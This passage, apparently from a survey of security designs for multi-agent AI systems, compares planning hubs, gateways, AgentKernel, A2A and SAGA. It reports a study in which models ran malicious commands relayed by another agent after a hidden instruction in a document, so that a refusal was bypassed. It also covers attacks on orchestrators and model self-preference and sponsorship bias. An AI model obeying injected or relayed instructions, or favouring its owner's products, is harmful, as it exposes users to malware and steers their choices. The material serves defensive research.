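Their remedy is to have a small model list every service that can handle the request and then pick one at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable service, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. When only two services were suitable, it missed 23% of them, which would be a serious problem for MetroHail if QuickRide were its only rival. Random selection also gives developers a reason to publish multiple copies of the same app to improve their chances of being picked.

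### Whether platform owners favour their own products

A platform's owner can influence the choice more easily than any app developer can, because the owner selects the planning model, writes its instructions and orders the list of apps. The evidence that owners use this power is mostly indirect.

Models show some loyalty to the companies that made them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tests, models overwhelmingly linked positive words to their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, its preferences followed that identity, so an owner might create a bias just by telling the planner which company it belongs to. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that models from some companies, but not all, play down their own maker's controversies more than those of other companies. Both studies examine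 models' answers, which may not predict which apps the models call.

Advertising gives owners a more direct motive. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the official documentation of mainstream assistants in May 2026 and found mostly clearly labelled adverts. ChatGPT, for example, may show them below its answers to some users. No documented system auctioned places inside the answer.

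Experiments suggest that sponsorship inside a conversation would be effective. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a study by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. The study did not find them significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Users can partly protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request for a comparison removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. Most users probably won't know to ask for a comparison.

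Favouritism may also develop without anyone planning it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a marketplace in which a ranking system learns what brings in revenue. The system can come to place the highest bidders where a shopping agent is most likely to choose them, even if nobody at the company knows that position affects the agent's choices.

None of these studies measures whether an agent platform sends extra work to its owner's apps. To measure this, an outside researcher would need the list of apps the planner considered for each request, and the owner controls the log that contains it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the law could put the burden of proof on the owner. Amazon, for instance, might have to show that its shopping assistant Rufus doesn't favor Amazon's own goods.

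### Enforcing rules without planning

One way to limit the hub's power is to let it enforce rules but not plan. The user's agent would choose the apps and write the calls, and the hub would act as a gateway, checking each call before passing it on. If the gateway blocked a call to MetroHail, the user's agent would at least receive an error, whereas it would get no signal if a planning hub left MetroHail out of its plan.

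Kim and Kang built a gateway of this kind to stop approved calls from reaching a different version of a tool. It doesn't check whether a call is sensible, and they leave resistance to prompt injection to other defences. Even this narrow job requires trusting the software that stores the original call, the registry of tool versions, and the people who analyse what each version does. The gateway also receives every call and its contents, so a dishonest operator could still collect the user's data.

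Kapoor and colleagues propose running the user's agent on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They think this would require wide access to computing power and to capable models that platform companies don't own, as well as open technical standards and regulation to protect competition. A user-controlled agent has no commercial reason to favour QuickRide, but it may still have the biases that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, because those biases are in the models.

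AgentKernel also separates enforcement from planning, but it covers more than tool calls. Programs must go through an operating system's kernel to reach files or devices, and Zou and colleagues want a similar layer for agents. It would verify who is acting, label and filter text before the model reads it, track where each stored memory came from, and check that a tool's actions on the machine stay within its permissions. For example, it could stop a tool with permission to read one folder from starting another program with wider access.

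This design relies on a local kernel and a remote registry that issues identities. If the kernel runs on the user's device, the data can stay there, but the kernel still controls everything the agent reads, remembers and does. The paper presents an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with existing systems. It lists no performance measurements among its contributions, so its claim that stronger security also makes agents more capable remains untested.

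### Direct contact between agents

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents work together without a hub. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, contacts the first agent over an encrypted connection and identifies it through ordinary web authentication. A payment agent could therefore identify the merchant, which an app in IsolateGPT can't do.

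In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) criticise A2A for having no way to specify or enforce which agents may contact which, leaving every agent to protect itself. They assessed the protocol in its first months, and it may have changed since.

The SAGA system adds a central service called the Provider, which registers users and agents and controls who may contact whom. The agents then talk directly, so the Provider doesn't relay or read their conversations.

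Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's. Both people have registered with the Provider, which used an outside service to verify their identities. Bob has registered his agent's address and keys, signing them with his own key. He has also uploaded a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy. The policy might allow 10 one-time keys to any calendar agent at Alice's company and 15 to Alice's. The most specific rule applies, so Alice's agent can have 15.

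1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact Bob's agent.
2. The Provider checks Bob's policy and the number of keys Alice's agent has left. If the policy allows contact, it sends the address of Bob's agent and one one-time key.
3. Alice's agent verifies Bob's signatures and connects to his agent, which verifies that the Provider has registered Alice's agent.
4. The two agents calculate a shared secret that the Provider can't calculate.
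5. Bob's agent uses a key derived from this secret to encrypt an access token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It sends the token to Alice's agent.
6. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request until it expires or runs out. It then has to go back to the Provider for another one-time key.

The shared secret comes from a standard method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Bob's agent has a secret number a for this one-time key, and Alice's agent has a long-term secret number b. The corresponding public keys are gᵃ and gᵇ, where g is a public number and all calculations use remainders after division by a large prime. Each agent combines its own secret with the other's public key, and both get the same result:

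(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The Provider has both public keys, but it can't feasibly work out gᵃᵇ from them.

Bob can limit the damage if someone takes over Alice's agent. If each token allows 10 requests, 15 one-time keys allow at most 150 requests before Bob has to renew the keys. He can also block the agent at any time. Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of hostile agent, and SAGA rejected seven of them at specific steps. The eighth had a valid token, so it could contact its victim until the token ran out.

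### SAGA's overhead

Most of the delay comes from contacting the Provider. If an agent sends m requests and each token allows Q of them, the total delay is:

(r + t) × ⌈m / Q⌉

Here r is the round-trip time to the Provider, t is about 7 milliseconds of cryptographic work, and the brackets mean rounding up. A larger Q reduces the delay but lets a hijacked agent make more requests.

Syros and colleagues measured three tasks with the agents in Asia and Europe, the Provider on the US west coast, and a limit of 10 requests per token. The agents completed every task. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each, which was about 0.3% of the time for scheduling a meeting, 0.6% for an expense report and 0.05% for writing a blog post. If one visit to the Provider adds 0.165 seconds, 100 requests would add 1.65 seconds at 10 requests per token and 16.5 seconds at one request per token.

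These percentages are small partly because the models were slow. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) repeated the tests with newer models and a Provider spread over several machines. Scheduling a meeting took about 9 seconds instead of 51, and SAGA added 0.32 seconds, or 3.6%. Neither result is comparable with IsolateGPT's slowdown, because SAGA controls only which agents may contact which. It doesn't isolate the agents' code or check their messages.

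### When the central service is compromised

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the rules, although it may try to learn who contacts whom. Laws and colleagues studied what happens if an attacker controls part of the Provider, and carried out 16 attacks. A corrupt Provider could register a user without verifying their identity, or give extra one-time keys to an agent that a user has blocked. It could also claim to have shut down a rogue agent while leaving it active. Because SAGA allows each person only one account, it might also lock someone out permanently by registering them incorrectly.

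One remedy is to run several copies of the Provider and accept a decision only if enough of them agree. Four copies can tolerate one malicious copy. This protects against false decisions, but it reduced the number of requests the system could handle to about 1% of the original. Another remedy is a trusted monitor that compares incoming requests with changes in the database. It preserved about 95% of the capacity and, in the tests, detected every attack after a short delay.

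Users can also audit the Provider themselves by sending test requests with known correct answers, such as an attempt to contact an agent they have just shut down. With m tests every δ seconds, a probability α that the Provider misbehaves on any one test, and a probability q that the test detects this, the expected time to detection is:

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

With four tests every 15 seconds and perfect detection, the formula gives an average detection time of about 20 seconds if the Provider misbehaves 30% of the time, and more than six minutes if it misbehaves 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that the Provider treats the auditors like everyone else. If it cheats only one person, audits by other people won't detect it.

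Neither extra copies nor audits prevent a corrupt Provider from leaking users' email addresses and login details. A compromised planning hub could leak far more, since it also has the contents of messages and files. Extra copies would also be harder to use for a planning hub, because two honest copies of a language model may write different plans for the same request.

### Agents that obey other agents

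Direct contact between agents also depends on how they respond to each other. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models from late 2024 to mid-2025 would follow an instruction to run malicious software on their host computer. The instruction reached the models in three ways.

| Source of the instruction | Models that complied |
|---|---|
| The user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
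| A document the agent looked up | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the two-agent test, the first agent answered the user's questions and could look up documents but not run commands. It read a document with a hidden instruction and passed the command to the second agent, which could run it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had all refused when they found the instruction in a document themselves, but they complied in this test. The user still received a correct answer and had no sign that anything was wrong.

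The percentages may make the models look less reliable than they are in practice. The researchers tried six versions of the instruction up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once. They also gave the agents only minimal security instructions.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it received the command without the surrounding text that might have raised suspicion. In a fairer comparison, a person would have sent the same bare command to the same agent. The result still shows that splitting a task between agents can remove a refusal that would have protected the user.

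SAGA wouldn't have stopped this attack if the user had allowed the two agents to communicate. A valid token proves which agent sent a request, but it doesn't show that the agent's owner wanted it. Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much either if the attack needs only one.

A central coordinator is vulnerable too. Syros and colleagues cite work by Triedman and colleagues, who used hostile text to attack orchestrators, the agents that assign work to others. A hijacked orchestrator can be more dangerous than a hijacked peer because the agents below it are designed to follow its instructions. In either arrangement, any agent that can run commands or move money needs its own limits that no message from another agent can override.

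### Choosing an arrangement for three tasks

| Arrangement | Who chooses the apps or agents | What the central part handles | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning hub | The hub | Requests, plans and data | The hub's judgement and its operator's honesty |
| Enforcing gateway | The user's agent | Every call and its contents | The gateway's rules and the user's own agent |
| A2A | The agents | Nothing | Web authentication and each agent's own defences |
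| SAGA | The agents, within users' contact policies | Identities, addresses, keys and policies | The Provider and each agent's own defences |
| AgentKernel | The agent running on the kernel | Everything the agent reads, stores and does | The kernel, its policies and the identity registry |

A small hub with a fixed plan is best for comparing fares. It should call every installed fare app, accept only a number from each, and show the numbers next to the apps' names. Because it calls all the apps, a bias towards QuickRide matters only if the hub fails to recognise MetroHail as a fare app. The hub could run on the user's own device, so that no company with a stake in the result controls the comparison. The user would not get advice that weighs price against waiting time or reviews. With A2A, the user's agent might read both apps' replies in one context, which would make the original fare attack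 possible again.

Attaching a file needs very little planning if the user names the file, the recipient and both apps. An enforcing gateway is enough. It can show the user one summary to approve and pass the file by reference. This is less convenient for the user, because a gateway can't work out which of two annual reports they meant. If the recipient's own agent collects the file, SAGA can verify that agent and limit its access, adding only a fraction of a second's delay. Both sides would then have to trust the same Provider, since Syros and colleagues have not yet designed a way for different Providers to work together.

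An agent that acts on instructions in an email, such as the one from the boss, can't follow a fixed plan and needs the most central control. Reading a message, opening a file and sending an email may each be allowed, even when together they send a private document to a stranger. A planning hub or a local kernel can follow the data through all three steps and ask the user before the last one. SAGA could help if the boss's agent sent the instructions directly, because the user's agent could then verify the sender, but not whether someone had hijacked the sender. Central control takes away much of the agent's independence and requires the user to let one component handle their messages, files and payments. Keeping that component on the user's own device reduces what a company can collect, but leaves the user responsible for keeping the device secure.
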